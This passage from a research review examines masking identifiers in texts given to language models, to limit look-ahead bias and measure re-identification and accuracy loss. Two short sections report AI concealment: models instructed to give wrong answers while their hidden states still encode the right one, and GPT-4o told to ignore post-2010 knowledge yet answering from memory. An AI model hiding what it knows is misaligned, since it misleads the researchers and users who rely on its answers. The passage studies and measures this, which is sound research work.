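4. The independent model guesses again. If either guess is still right, the cycle starts again with instructions to mask more aggressively.

Wu and colleagues allow at most three rounds and then keep the last version, even if it failed the test. A single document can therefore require up to 12 steps.

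Wu and colleagues, following the original method, count the company as identified if the guessed name scores at least 75 out of 100 for similarity to the real one. The program sorts the words in both names before comparing them, so word order doesn't affect the score. The date counts as identified if the guess is within seven days of the real date.

Both parts of the rule can miss a correct identification. If the model answers "Google" but the records list the company as "Alphabet", the score is far below 75 and the text passes. A date guess that is in the right quarter but ten days off also counts as a failure, although knowing the company and the quarter could be enough for the model to recall the results.

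After a round or two, the Brackmoor passage might read:

> Sales at Entity_A rose in the latest quarter. Its chief executive said that a healthcare provider had ordered some of its devices since a product withdrawal. The company plans to shut a factory and reduce its workforce.

This would be very hard to trace to Brackmoor, but the reader can no longer tell whether sales rose by 6% or 60%, or whether the company is laying off 300 people or 30,000.

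The changes in the Apple call were milder. "Please note" became "Please be aware", and "SEC" became "the regulatory body". The paraphrase kept the word "today", which spaCy's model had hidden. It also replaced "materially" with "significantly" in a warning that results might differ from the forecast. In American securities law, "material" is a technical term for information that would matter to a reasonable investor. The change probably has little effect on a sentiment rating, but it could matter in a legal analysis.

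In a seminar abstract on the original method, Mullins reports results for more than 500,000 financial news articles. After neutering, ChatGPT and other models identified the company no more often than chance. When they failed to identify it, the original and neutered texts matched in sentiment more than 90% of the time and predicted share prices about equally well. Mullins and colleagues also applied the method to longer texts, including earnings calls and the sections of company reports where managers discuss their results.

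The procedure keeps rewriting any text that fails the test, which partly explains the testing model's low identification rate. Other models also failed to identify the texts, which is more informative. Longer texts contain more clues, and Wu and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini could still name the company behind some of their neutered transcripts.

An agreement rate just above 90% means the rating changed for nearly one article in ten. Some of these changes may be improvements, since neutering is meant to remove the influence of the company's name. Others may come from facts lost in the rewriting.

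The abstract also treats the difference in predictive power between the two versions as an upper bound on look-ahead bias. This holds only if hiding names doesn't also improve the predictions. Glasserman and Lin found that it did improve predictions before the cutoff, so the same calculation on their results would give a negative upper bound, which is impossible.

Neutering also takes more computing than tagging, because a model has to rewrite the entire text. Wu and colleagues left out 99 transcripts longer than 15,000 tokens because GPT-4o-mini could produce only about 16,000 tokens at once.

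### Swapping in other real names

Greve and Sablica used real names from other companies' documents as replacements, rather than labels. They adapted the idea from data swapping, a technique for protecting people in published statistics. If a statistical office swaps the home towns of two people in a dataset, the total for each town stays correct, but an outsider can no longer rely on the town to identify either person.

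Greve and Sablica use the opening of AMD's January 2015 earnings call to show why removing names is not enough. They removed the names of the company and its executives, but they report that many language models could still identify AMD. The text mentioned a "Financial Analyst Day" on May 6 in New York. None of these details would identify the company alone, but together they do. Statisticians call such details quasi-identifiers.

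Greve and Sablica's procedure has four main steps:

1. Divide each transcript into short chunks, each on a single topic.
2. Replace the company's name, web addresses and executives' names with labels.
3. Convert each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and group chunks with similar embeddings.
4. Choose two chunks from the same group but different companies, and exchange some of their names for names of the same type.

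Grouping the chunks makes it more likely that a name will fit its new context. Suppose another company's transcript reports that Calder Clinics has ordered a monitor called Lumetra. Swapping the customer and the product would give:

> [Company Name] reported today that first-quarter revenue rose 6% to $412 million. Chief executive [Executive1] said that Calder Clinics had ordered 9,000 Lumetra heart monitors since the recall in March. [Company Name] will close its plant in Dayton and lay off 300 people.

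This preserves all the figures and reads almost like ordinary text. To decide which types of name to swap and how often, Greve and Sablica weighed the usefulness of the text against the risk of identification. They measured usefulness by how well the embeddings of the altered chunks still fitted the original groups. For risk, they counted combinations of names that occur in only one chunk:

risk = 1 − (unique combinations swapped / all unique combinations) × p

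Here p is the estimated share of these combinations that would still be unique in a much larger collection of similar texts. If the program swaps two of 100 unique combinations and p is 0.5, the risk falls from 1 to 0.99 rather than 0.98, because on average only one of the two was rare enough to identify a company.

In tests on 35 earnings calls from the first quarter of 2018, swapping the names of organisations and products gave the best balance in nearly all the settings considered realistic. Even with the company's own name hidden, Gemini 2.5 Flash identified the right company for 93% of the chunks selected for swapping. After the swaps, that fell to 60%. GPT-4o fell from 89% to 56%.

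These figures cover only the swapped chunks, which were about 4% of all chunks. The program made about 36 swaps per run before it ran out of suitable pairs. A model that reads a whole transcript would therefore see mostly text without swapped names, and would probably identify the company more easily.

Swapping also creates a risk that placeholders don't, because a real name may lead the model to use information about the wrong company. This happened with chunks from Cadence and Synopsys, two rival makers of chip-design software. After the swap, both Gemini and GPT-4o attributed each company's chunk to the other. The Cadence chunk now mentioned IC Validator, a Synopsys product.

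If the model were rating sentiment, its associations with Synopsys could then affect its rating of Cadence, so the swap would have replaced one distraction with another. Greve and Sablica's measure of usefulness might not detect this, because a text's embedding can stay much the same even if the new name changes the model's rating.

### What to hide

Wu and colleagues list ten finance and accounting studies that hide identifying details because of look-ahead bias. Three replace names and also rewrite the context. The other seven alter only chosen identifiers. Five of these hide the names of products as well as companies or people, one hides only companies or people, and one hides only dates. Seven of the ten studies use the altered text only as a check on their main results.

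What to hide also depends on the research question. *Multidimensional Views Behind Target-Price Revisions* compares language-model scores of analysts' reports with changes in the analysts' target prices (the prices they expect the shares to reach). A report that announces a higher target would give the model the answer. The study therefore hides the target, percentages calculated from it, and any statement that the analyst has raised, lowered or kept it. It also hides the company's name and ticker, but keeps other financial forecasts and the analyst's reasoning. To measure the influence of the company's identity and the target price separately, it also scores the reports with nothing hidden, with only the company hidden, and with only the target price hidden.

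Researchers should hide the details they choose throughout the prompt, because one name in the instructions can undo the masking of the document. When Li and colleagues tested placeholders on trading decisions, they replaced names and tickers in both the system message, which contains the general instructions, and the financial data. But they left the date visible, which is another possible cue.

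### Numbers and dates

A program that masks every entity also hides numbers and dates. The table gives the average number of entities that spaCy's model found in the transcripts and headlines collected by Wu and colleagues.

| Category | Examples | Per transcript | Per headline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | dates, sums of money, percentages | 325 | 0.68 |
| Agents | people, organisations, nationalities | 197 | 1.13 |
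| Places | countries, cities, buildings | 31 | 0.15 |
| Others | products, events, laws | 18 | 0.08 |

Dates and periods make up about a third of the entities in the transcripts. Entities of all types account for 19% of the text of an average transcript and 38% of an average headline. Masking every entity in a headline can leave little to analyse, which may help explain why Glasserman and Lin were dissatisfied with spaCy.

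Some numbers, such as account numbers, matter only as identifiers and can usually be replaced with any others in the same format without affecting the analysis. But a company's revenue may be essential to the analysis and also precise enough to identify the company. In the Brackmoor passage, one could keep the 6% growth rate, which many companies might share, and round $412 million to "about $400 million". If the size of the workforce is known, one could also express the 300 job cuts as a percentage of it. The percentage would be more informative than CARDINAL_2 and less revealing than the exact number.

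Dates need similar care. Hiding "today" achieves nothing if the text gives no other date, and "March" reveals more when the year is also known. Greve and Sablica left dates unchanged because all their transcripts came from the same quarter and they wanted to keep the transcripts comparable. When the order of events matters, day counts can replace dates, as in the trading benchmark by Zhu and colleagues. This preserves the order and the intervals while hiding the calendar date.

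### Keeping labels consistent and restoring names

A single label such as "Blahblahblah" can work for a headline about one company, but a longer text usually needs a different label for each entity. Li and colleagues, for example, replace Tesla with "[company 1]" and its ticker, TSLA, with "[ticker 1]". If entities are numbered in order of appearance and the numbering restarts with each document, ORG_1 may be Brackmoor in one document and Merrow Hospitals in the next. That doesn't matter if the model rates each document separately. If it has to combine documents, they need a shared table of names and labels, as with Cuccarese's gene codes, though this also gives the model more clues to each entity's identity.

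A program can also use the table to restore the real names in the output. If the model writes "ORG_1 should delay the closure", the program changes the sentence to "Brackmoor Medical should delay the closure". It has to match whole labels, because otherwise replacing ORG_1 would also turn ORG_12 into "Brackmoor Medical2". The program may also miss labels that the model has changed, such as "Organisation 1" instead of ORG_1.

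Attic Security's *Why LLMs Hate Fake Data*, a security company's account of its own product, describes similar problems with computer logs. The company first replaced email addresses with bracketed labels such as "[User_1]" before sending the logs to Claude, and Claude made things up. The company says Claude wrote correct database queries once the labels looked like real email addresses. Claude sometimes shortened an address to the username, so the program now stores both forms and can translate either one back. The company gives no measurements to support its account, but storing short forms is a sensible precaution with any kind of label.

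Masking caused another problem that restoring the names afterwards could not fix. According to Attic Security, Claude usually raises an alarm when the same user logs in from the Netherlands and then from Russia, but masking removed the details it needed to do this. A program could avoid the problem by calculating the distance and time between the two logins before hiding the locations, and including those figures in the prompt.

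After some kinds of replacement, the original names can't be restored reliably. "Blahblahblah" may stand for a company, its product or both. A neutered text may say "a healthcare provider" where the original named Merrow Hospitals, which leaves no label to look up. After a swap, a program that changes every "Calder Clinics" back to "Merrow Hospitals" will make a mistake if the original document also mentioned Calder Clinics. A researcher who only wants a sentiment score doesn't need the names restored, but someone who needs a readable report with the real names should use a distinct label for each entity.

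## Can the model still tell who the text is about?

Often it can, because a text about a company usually contains facts that fit only a few companies. For example, a model might have to identify the invented company Brackmoor among 4,000 listed companies, using the passage about it after a program has replaced the names of the company and its product. The proportions in this table are also invented, but they illustrate how quickly ordinary details shorten the list.

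| Clue left in the text | Share of remaining companies that fit | Companies left |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 4,000 |
| It makes medical devices | 1 in 25 | 160 |
| It sells heart monitors | 1 in 8 | 20 |
| It recalled a product in March | 1 in 5 | 4 |
| Its quarterly revenue was $412 million | 1 in 4 | 1 |

Such clues can be measured in bits, where a one-bit clue halves the list of possible companies. Singling out one company in 4,000 takes log₂ 4,000 bits, or about 12. The four clues supply 4.6, 3, 2.3 and 2 bits. The passage also names the chief executive, a customer and the factory town, which are not in the table.

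Hiding the revenue would leave four possible companies, so a random guess would be right a quarter of the time. A clue only helps if the model has learned the relevant fact. Its training data may include a lot about a recall by a large company and nothing about one by a small company, so the same masked sentence can identify the large company but not the small one.

Figures can reveal a subject even when its name is missing. *In-Context Molecular Property Prediction with LLMs* (2026) describes tests that gave models the values of a chemical property, such as boiling point, for a set of substances without naming the property. When the values were unaltered, models that had memorized them evidently identified the property and recalled the answer. Cuccarese rescaled the stock market data for a similar reason.

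### What GPT-4o remembered and recognised

Look-ahead bias requires a model to recognise the subject and remember what happened to it. In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) tested both abilities in GPT-4o, whose training data ended in October 2023. To test its memory, they asked it for economic figures, giving only the series name and date. They also showed it each day's front-page headlines from *The Wall Street Journal* and asked it for the date.

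| Task | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| US unemployment rate | Average error of 0.03 percentage points | 0.26 points |
| US economic growth | Average error of 0.15 percentage points | 0.95 points |
| S&P 500 closing level | Average error of 0.61% | 16.87% |
| Month and year of the headlines | 90.4% correct | 20.7% correct |

The earlier period covers more than 33 years, and an average error of 0.03 points over that many months can only come from memory. GPT-4o's recall was also more accurate for large companies. Its average error on month-end share prices from 2014 to the cutoff was 3.2% for the largest fifth of companies and 15.2% for the smallest fifth.

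Lopez-Lira and colleagues tested recognition on chief executives' opening statements from earnings calls between 2006 and September 2023. They masked the statements with entity neutering and asked GPT-4o to identify the company, quarter and year. In a statement from the furniture maker Ethan Allen, placeholders had replaced the names, figures, places and dates, but GPT-4o still identified the company, the quarter and the year, 2018.

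That statement contains several clues, although Lopez-Lira and colleagues describe its wording as generic. It mentions wholesale and retail backlogs, design centers and a change in tax laws that had helped earnings. Few companies both make goods and run design centers, and a cut in the US corporate tax rate took effect in 2018.

The table gives the results for three well-known companies and for a wider sample grouped by size.

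| Companies | Company correct | Year correct | Quarter and year correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 100% | 96% | 93% |
| Meta | 100% | 73% | 2% |
| Microsoft | 100% | 62% | 1% |
| Largest third | 66% | 45% | 8% |
| Middle third | 41% | 40% | 7% |
| Smallest third | 31% | 33% | 6% |

The figures for quarters are probably misleading. GPT-4o got the year right for 73% of Meta's calls, so choosing a quarter at random would have given the right quarter and year about 18% of the time, not the 2% reported. GPT-4o may have named the quarter that the results covered, while the records listed the quarter in which the call took place. These differ for most companies but match for Apple, which reports on its first financial quarter in January. If so, GPT-4o recognised the dates of many more calls than the table shows.

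News headlines contain fewer clues. For the largest tenth of companies, GPT-4o identified the company from a single masked headline 7.5% of the time. Its success rate rose to 56% when it saw at least ten headlines about the same company from the same month.

GPT-4o did not need to have seen the events in training to recognise the company. Across companies of all sizes, it named the company for 21% of the monthly groups from before its cutoff and 29% of those from after it, though the later figure is based on only 133 groups. A model can therefore recognise a company in today's news from what it already knows about the business, which can cause distraction but not look-ahead bias.

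### How much does stronger masking help?

Wu and colleagues compared two kinds of masking on earnings calls held after GPT-4o-mini's training cutoff, so the model had to infer the company from clues. When spaCy's model masked the calls, GPT-4o-mini still named 66.88% of the companies, and it gave the right ticker for 53.90% and the right date for 6.03%. After entity neutering, which adds paraphrasing, it named 9.04% of the companies and gave the right date for 2.81%.

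Paraphrasing and heavier masking clearly helped against GPT-4o-mini, but Wu and colleagues used that model for both the masking and the final test, so the 9% may not hold for a stronger model. In the study by Lopez-Lira and colleagues, GPT-4o named between 31% and 66% of companies from their neutered statements, depending on company size. The two studies used different companies and periods, and the rewriting may have been less thorough in one of them, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap was due to the stronger model.

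More recent commercial models also recognise companies in carefully masked news. In *Thinking Fast, Trading Late*, Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues (2026) replaced company names, people's names, tickers and dates in news about S&P 500 companies, and removed every percentage price change. They kept figures such as revenue and earnings per share because these were the news. A separate program, written without the masking program's rules, then searched for anything the masking had missed. Names, tickers and dates remained in less than half a percent of the texts.

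The models had to choose the right company from four in the same sector. Commercial models succeeded in 62% to 74% of cases, compared with a baseline of 28%. Laya, a model with openly available weights, succeeded in only 32%. Since almost no names had slipped through, the commercial models must have recognised most of these companies from the content of the news. (When models in the trading benchmark by Zhu and colleagues saw only price and volume data, they rarely identified the stock.)

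Dates can be just as hard to hide. *Uncovering Salience-Driven Dynamics in Consumer Confidence with Generative Social Simulation* (Lin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes ConsumerSim, a system that forecasts consumer confidence by using a language model to simulate how individual households would respond to economic news. When the prompt gave the date, the model, gpt-6-luna, could reproduce the University of Michigan's consumer confidence index from memory with a typical error of only 0.09 points. Lin and colleagues therefore gave it undated snapshots containing economic indicators and headlines but no index values.

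They then checked whether removing the dates had hidden the period. They showed gpt-6-luna the snapshot for each of 147 months from July 2014 to September 2026 and asked three times which month it was. It named the exact month in 81% of queries and came within one month for 99% of the months. It missed by more than that only for August and September 2026, apparently because its training data ended before then.

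### Naming, recognising and using

Naming the subject when asked, recognising it without saying so and using that knowledge in an answer are three different things. A model that rates the tone of a masked earnings call may never consider which company is speaking, even if it could name the company when asked. It may also recognise the company without mentioning it in its explanation, or recognise it and still base the rating only on the text.

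A model's failure to name a subject is weak evidence that it doesn't recognise the subject. Lopez-Lira and colleagues found that GPT-4o sometimes withheld figures it knew. They told it to ignore everything after 2010 and asked for economic growth in 51 later quarters. When this instruction appeared only in the general instructions, GPT-4o declined to answer once, and its other answers were off by an average of 0.05 percentage points. When the user's message repeated the instruction, GPT-4o declined 38 times, and its other answers were off by an average of 0.59 points.

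Researchers can look for unstated knowledge in a model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it calculates while processing a prompt. In *Revealing economic facts*, Buckmann, Nguyen and Hill (2025) gave models unfinished sentences such as "The population in Orange County, California in 2019 was". They compared each model's completion with an estimate calculated from its hidden states using a simple linear formula. For common statistics such as population, the completions were about as good or better. For less common ones, such as the share of mortgages in arrears, the estimates from hidden states usually ranked counties better. But the formula was fitted to known values from other counties, so its better results don't mean that the model had stored each figure without reporting it.

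Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, looked for answers that models were concealing. The method comes from a police technique in which an examiner shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible false ones and looks for a stronger reaction. Dingeto gave models multiple-choice questions and calculated a score for each option:

score of option j = ⟨x_j, w⟩

Here x_j is the hidden state at the end of option j. The direction w is the average difference between the hidden states of right and wrong options, calculated from other questions the model can answer. The highest-scoring option is the one the model appears to represent as correct.

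When Dingeto told eight models to give wrong answers to questions they could answer, this score still picked out the right option 70% to 87% of the time. For questions the models couldn't answer, the figure was 28% to 40%, where chance was 25%. A model's hidden states can therefore indicate the right answer even when the model gives a different one. Neither study used masked texts. A researcher could adapt Dingeto's test to them by offering several companies as options, but the test requires access to hidden states, which commercial services generally don't provide.

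### Does recognition change the answer?

Lopez-Lira and colleagues define successful masking by its effect on answers. Let f_all be the real model and f_t an imaginary one with the same training procedure but no text from after date t. Masking a text from date t removes look-ahead bias if

f_all(masked text) = f_t(masked text)

They then argue that if the real model can name the company, this condition fails. That doesn't follow from their definition, which concerns only the model's answer to the task. A model might name Ethan Allen on request and still rate the masked statement exactly as a model without later knowledge would. Naming the company shows that bias is possible, but finding out whether it occurred takes another test.

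Lin and colleagues tried to find out whether ConsumerSim's forecasts relied on gpt-6-luna's memory. They asked the model to state the value of the confidence index for each undated snapshot and measured how far each answer was from the true value. Their first test was whether the forecasts contained the same errors. Suppose the index rose from 70 to 72 but the model remembers 75. A forecast based on memory would predict a rise of five points instead of two. A regression can detect this pattern:

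predicted change = a + b × actual change + c × recall error + e

If the forecasts copied the remembered values, c would be 1. The estimate was −0.13 with a standard error of 0.12, so it was not significantly different from zero. When gpt-6-luna forecast the index directly, without simulated households, its forecasts also showed no sign of the recall errors.

The other test compared forecasts across months by how well the model had memorized each month's index value. If memorization made the forecasts accurate, they should have been best for the months it had memorized best. Lin and colleagues measured how much the forecasts improved on simply repeating the previous month's value.

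| Model's recall of the index | Months | Error of the simple forecast | Error of ConsumerSim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within one point | 67 | 3.44 | 3.48 |
| Off by more than one point | 80 | 4.73 | 3.85 |

ConsumerSim improved on the simple forecast only in the months that the model remembered poorly. Lin and colleagues conclude that the forecasts did not draw on the model's memory of the index.

Another comparison of their figures supports this. gpt-6-luna was off by 2.2 points on average when they asked it what the index had been, but by about 3.5 when they asked it to forecast the index from the same snapshots, so it would have done better by giving the value it remembered.

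However, these tests only check for memory of the index. A model that recognises April 2020 may know how badly the pandemic affected households without remembering the exact index value. That knowledge would help most in turbulent months, whose index values gpt-6-luna tended to remember poorly. The second test could therefore give the same result even if the model used hindsight. The false-date test by Eliseev and Seleznev checks more directly whether a model uses hindsight, because it changes only the apparent period.

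Dehkordi and colleagues also found little sign that recognition affected forecasts. For one commercial model, the average daily correlation between its ranking of companies and their price movements was 0.026 with masked news and 0.029 with the names restored. This comparison is inconclusive because the model could often recognise the company even when the news was masked.

The timing of the price movements is more informative. The commercial models' readings of the morning's news correlated weakly with overnight price changes (0.074 to 0.077) and about zero with price changes during the rest of the trading day. A model that had memorized how the shares moved should have done better. The models came out after the test period, but their training data may not have covered it, in which case they could not have memorized the outcomes.

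### What makes a good test?

The model that tries to identify who the masked texts are about, often called the attacker, should be at least as capable as the model that will analyse them. It should also receive as much text as the real task provides, since ten headlines reveal far more than one. Giving the attacker a list of plausible candidates can reveal weaker recognition, because it may pick out a name it could not produce unaided.

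An attacker can also learn from examples. Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models (or Humans) Disentangle Text?*, had GPT-4 rewrite Amazon reviews to hide whether they were positive or negative. They then trained a simple classifier on rewritten reviews with known labels and tested it on others. It was right 75.7% of the time, compared with 88.5% for the original reviews and about 50% for guessing. Opinions are harder to remove than a name because they are spread throughout a review, but the clues to a company's identity can be spread through a text in the same way.

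Even a strong attacker can prove only that masking failed, not that it worked. Lopez-Lira and colleagues point out that a different prompt might reveal knowledge the first one missed, so any measured recognition rate is a lower bound.

A recognition rate also needs to be compared with a suitable baseline. GPT-4o named the right company from a single headline 7.5% of the time when tested on the largest companies. A model could have scored 7.0% without reading the headlines, by always naming the company with the most of them. Picking one of the companies at random would be expected to score 1.4%.

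In another test, Lopez-Lira and colleagues reduced each headline to a masked sentence about its economic effect and asked GPT-4o which of five industries the company belonged to. It was right for 62% of consumer companies, well above the 20% expected by chance, but it scored below 20% for technology, health and manufacturing companies. Its accuracy across all five industries works out to about 25%, so it probably answered "consumer" very often.

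Asking a model whether it recognises something raises a similar problem, because its report is a poor guide to which answers depend on what it remembers. In a test described in *Identity or Evidence?* (2026), models reported recognising 73.4% of the pairs in a life-science benchmark, but also 6.3% of pairs that were absent from the records. Whether a model reported recognising a pair was also unrelated to what it predicted for that pair when given no supporting evidence.

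The test needs enough texts to distinguish recognition from luck. With a baseline rate p and n independent texts, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

With a baseline of 28% and 200 texts, the standard error is about 3.2 percentage points. A score of 32% would be well within the range of chance, while 62% would be more than ten standard errors above the baseline.

Researchers should decide in advance what score would count as failure. Dehkordi and colleagues did this before they screened six commercial models, and all six recognised companies too often to pass. They kept three of the models for comparison but reported that these had failed.

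Finally, researchers should repeat the test for each new model, because newer models know more and are better at combining clues. For example, a successor to gpt-6-luna whose training data include the late summer of 2026 could easily date the two snapshots that gpt-6-luna misplaced by several months.

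## How much accuracy is lost on ordinary tasks, and does the kind of placeholder matter?

Masking can remove information a model needs for its task. Deußer, Hahnbück and colleagues (2026) tested how much this affects accuracy in *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models*. They gave five models 6,210 questions from eleven published tests. Each model answered every question twice, once in its original form and once with identifying details replaced. For example, "London" became LOC-1 wherever it appeared in a prompt, and "Berlin" became LOC-2. A program restored the original names in the answers before scoring, so a model that answered "LOC-1" got credit for "London".

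The five models were GPT-4o mini, Teuken-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-27B and Qwen2.5-72B. The table gives GPT-4o mini's scores on a scale from 0 to 1, and the average change across all five models in points, where one point is 0.01.

| Test | What it covers | GPT-4o mini, original | GPT-4o mini, masked | Average change, five models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | School science | 0.62 | 0.64 | −1.2 points |
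| BIG-Bench Hard | Difficult reasoning | 0.24 | 0.21 | −2.6 |
| EQ-Bench | Emotional intelligence | 0.74 | 0.72 | −1.4 |
| HellaSwag | Common sense | 0.77 | 0.74 | −1.8 |
| IFEval | Following instructions | 0.81 | 0.77 | −3.8 |
| MedQA | Medicine | 0.88 | 0.83 | −4.4 |
| MMLU-Pro | Academic and professional knowledge | 0.63 | 0.55 | −6.4 |
| MuSR | Multi-step reasoning | 0.70 | 0.70 | −0.8 |
| RGB | Answering from retrieved documents | 0.80 | 0.32 | −34.6 |
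| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.61 | 0.60 | +3.8 |
| WMT 2014 | English–German translation | 0.30 | 0.27 | −2.8 |

Most losses were small. On tests other than RGB, no model lost more than 10 points, and the average loss was about 2 points. With 500 questions, a score near 0.8 has a standard error of almost 2 points, so many individual differences could be noise. But 43 of the 55 scores fell and only 7 rose, which suggests a real loss of accuracy overall.

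The exception was RGB, which gives a model a question along with retrieved documents and tests whether it can ignore irrelevant material and combine the relevant parts. Even Teuken, which lost little on other tests, fell by 22 points. The number of replacements alone doesn't explain this. RGB prompts averaged 79 masked mentions and MuSR prompts averaged 67, yet the models lost less than a point on MuSR. One possible reason is that the MuSR mentions referred to only about 9 different entities, compared with 35 in RGB, so the model had fewer labels to keep track of. Deußer and colleagues found no significant correlation between the loss and the number of entities, but eleven tests are too few to rule one out.

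Masking doesn't always harm answers based on retrieved documents. *RAGAL* (2026) describes a government agency's technical support assistant, which searches old tickets. Its developers replaced usernames, project codes and similar details with placeholders in 81% of the tickets, and the assistant's answers improved in their evaluation. A username in an old ticket is rarely the answer to a technical question, whereas the answer to an RGB question is often a name or a date. *Not All Entities are Created Equal* (2026) warns that hiding all sensitive entities in the same way may remove information needed for answers, and proposes using context to choose which ones to hide.

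On TruthfulQA, four of the five models did better with labels, with Llama-3.1-8B gaining 8 points. (The paper's text says that no model did worse, but its table shows GPT-4o mini falling from 0.61 to 0.60.) Deußer and colleagues suggest that names trigger false associations from training. This is plausible, but in their own TruthfulQA example, the label made the answer worse. Asked which country in Europe has the most Nobel laureates in science, the model correctly answered the United Kingdom. When LOC-4 replaced "Europe", it wrote "COUNTRY NAME" instead of an answer. The tool also made about 13 replacements in an average TruthfulQA prompt of only 145 tokens, so the gains could have come from changes to other parts of the prompt.

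### Masking too much and scoring badly

Deußer and colleagues' tool was a small language model they had tuned to miss as few identifying details as possible. It found over 91% of them but, like spaCy's model, also hid words that identify nobody, even in questions that contained nothing private. In a question about solar eclipses, it replaced "Earth" and "Sun" but not "Moon". The correct option became "the Moon blocks the LOC-1 from the LOC-2", and the model answering the question chose a different one. In an economics question, the euro rose from $1.36 to $1.40, but the tool hid both prices, so it was impossible to tell which way the exchange rate had moved.

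The tool sometimes used invented names instead of labels. For example, it replaced "NASA" with "TerraSource" and gave a patient's wife the name "Azalea Kahler". The main results therefore reflect a mixture of labels and invented names.

Scoring errors affected the results too. In one medical question, the tool hid three of the four answer options, mistaking them for products. The model chose option A, the only one it could still read, and received full credit. Deußer and colleagues call this a coincidental improvement, but they list C as the correct answer. The scoring program may have given credit because the response mentioned the letter C in passing. In a question about the Mars rover Spirit, the model picked the right option in both the original and masked versions. It received no credit for the original, where it wrote the option out in full, but full credit for the masked version, where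 it gave only the letter.

Such scoring errors may have been common. Teuken scored 0.00 on ARC both with and without names, while guessing among four options would give about 0.25, so it probably answered in a format that the scoring program did not accept. These errors can lower the score with names or the score without them, so there is no simple way to correct for them, and a gap of a few points on one test is weak evidence about the effect of names.

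Over-masking also causes problems in practice. The program behind the support assistant in *RAGAL* mistook two common Romanian words for usernames and hid them throughout the archive. This degraded about 3,000 passages over eleven days before a search result revealed the mistake. The lost words can matter more in medicine. *Not What the Doctor Ordered* (2025) reports that all the tools it tested removed much more from clinical notes than necessary. For one tool, 444 of 500 redactions in a set of notes affected clinically relevant information, and physicians judged most of these changes to have high clinical impact.

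### Do stronger models lose more?

Over the eleven tests, Qwen2.5-72B lost an average of 6.9 points and GPT-4o mini 6.8, compared with 2.3 for Teuken, the weakest model. Deußer and colleagues conclude that capable models rely more on specific names. But weaker models have fewer points to lose, and the losses are closer as a share of each model's original average score: 8% for Teuken, about 9% each for Llama and Gemma, 10% for Qwen and 11% for GPT-4o mini. RGB accounts for most of the remaining difference. Without it, every model lost an average of between 2.2 and 3.2 points except Teuken, which lost 0.3 but had scored close to zero on two tests to begin with.

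All five models date from 2024, so their results don't show how much current models depend on names. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test on nine mostly newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6. They prepared 12 questions about each of 100 introductions to Wikipedia articles on famous topics, then made ten fictitious versions of every introduction, with realistic invented names, numbers and dates. Rules kept each version coherent, so that the dead and injured still added up to the stated number of casualties and events stayed in the right order. Human annotators spent about 200 hours checking the texts and questions.

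All nine models did significantly worse on reasoning questions whose answers changed with the text. GPT-OSS-20B, for example, lost 7.0 percentage points. The largest significant drop for any type of question was 15.7 points, for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct on inferences that did not mainly involve arithmetic or dates. The models rarely gave the real-world answer by mistake, so they were not simply reciting remembered facts. Familiar subjects seem to have made the texts easier to reason about in some other way. Tighidet and colleagues changed names, numbers and dates together, so changing only the names might have lowered accuracy less.

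*Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers* (2026) describes a test of 508 multiple-choice questions about scenes in which a model must see through mock politeness. The researchers changed only the characters' names, keeping their ranks, relationships and dialogue. Four models, including Qwen3.8-Max and DeepSeek V4 Pro, lost between 3.5 and 9.7 points on average, with Qwen3.8-Max losing the most. A fifth model, CPR, which the researchers trained themselves, kept its overall accuracy. The other models may have recognised some characters and remembered the plot, so part of their original score may not have come from reading the scene.

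### Why distinct labels work better

Deußer and colleagues also compared five kinds of replacement, using GPT-4o mini on MedQA, MuSR and RGB. The differences were clearest on MuSR.

| Replacement | "London" becomes | MuSR score |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent label | LOC-1 | 0.70 |
| Random string, always the same for one name | Xj92Lp | Similar or slightly lower |
| Partly hidden name | Lo\*\*\*\* | Similar or slightly lower |
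| Category only | CITY | 0.58 |
| Redaction | REDACTED | 0.52 |

The paper gives the score with the original names as 0.70 in one place and 0.73 in another. Consistent labels therefore lower the score by 0 to 3 percentage points, category names by 12 to 15, and redaction by 18 to 21. The difference between consistent labels and category names is 45 of the 375 MuSR questions, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

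Category names and redaction do worse because they make different entities look the same. Suppose a story has four suspects, and one accuses another of lying. "PERSON_2 accused PERSON_4" hides their names but still shows which suspect accused which. "PERSON accused PERSON" could refer to any of 4 × 3 = 12 pairs, and the reader can't connect either person with what they do later in the story.

*The Empirical Impact of Data Sanitization on Language Models* (Pal, Bhargava and colleagues, 2024) reports an extreme loss of accuracy on a puzzle about seven friends who swap books. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered every question correctly with the original text. Replacing every friend's name with NAME and every book title with WORK_OF_ART cut its accuracy to 4.8%. That is lower than the 14% expected from guessing, probably because Claude tended to point out the missing information instead of choosing an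 answer. With only places, organisations and dates hidden, it scored 93%. Shared labels hardly mattered on film reviews, since the tone of a review rarely depends on telling the people in it apart. Claude judged whether a review was favourable with 95.8% accuracy before masking and 95.5% after.

Part of the advantage of distinct labels comes from how answers are scored. When several names share a label, a program can't restore the original names, so scoring may count some answers as wrong because they lack the expected name, as Deußer and colleagues acknowledge.

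A label can also indicate the kind of thing it replaces. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *MemPrivacy*, tested numbered labels such as EMAIL_1 in systems that let an AI assistant remember facts about its user. These labels reduced the systems' usefulness by at most 1.6%, less than other ways of masking did. In Deußer and colleagues' experiment, random strings did about as well as labels with a category, perhaps because the surrounding sentence often makes the category clear.

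Another option is to replace identifiers with realistic false details. *SurrogateShield* (2026) reports a semantic similarity score of 94.85% for this method, compared with 81.59% for placeholders. The score measures how close two texts are in meaning, not whether a model completes a task correctly.

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Say Something Else*, tested a related idea on seven models that drafted messages for users with something to hide, such as an employee who needs time off for a job interview but doesn't want to tell the boss why. Substituting another plausible reason preserved 98.5% of the messages' usefulness, as rated by another model. Leaving the reason out preserved 86.6%, and giving a vague reason preserved slightly less. This matches the advantage of specific replacements over deletion and categories, but here the model knew the truth and could choose a substitute that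 served the user's purpose, which a program that replaces names automatically can't do.

### Do the labels survive the model's answer?

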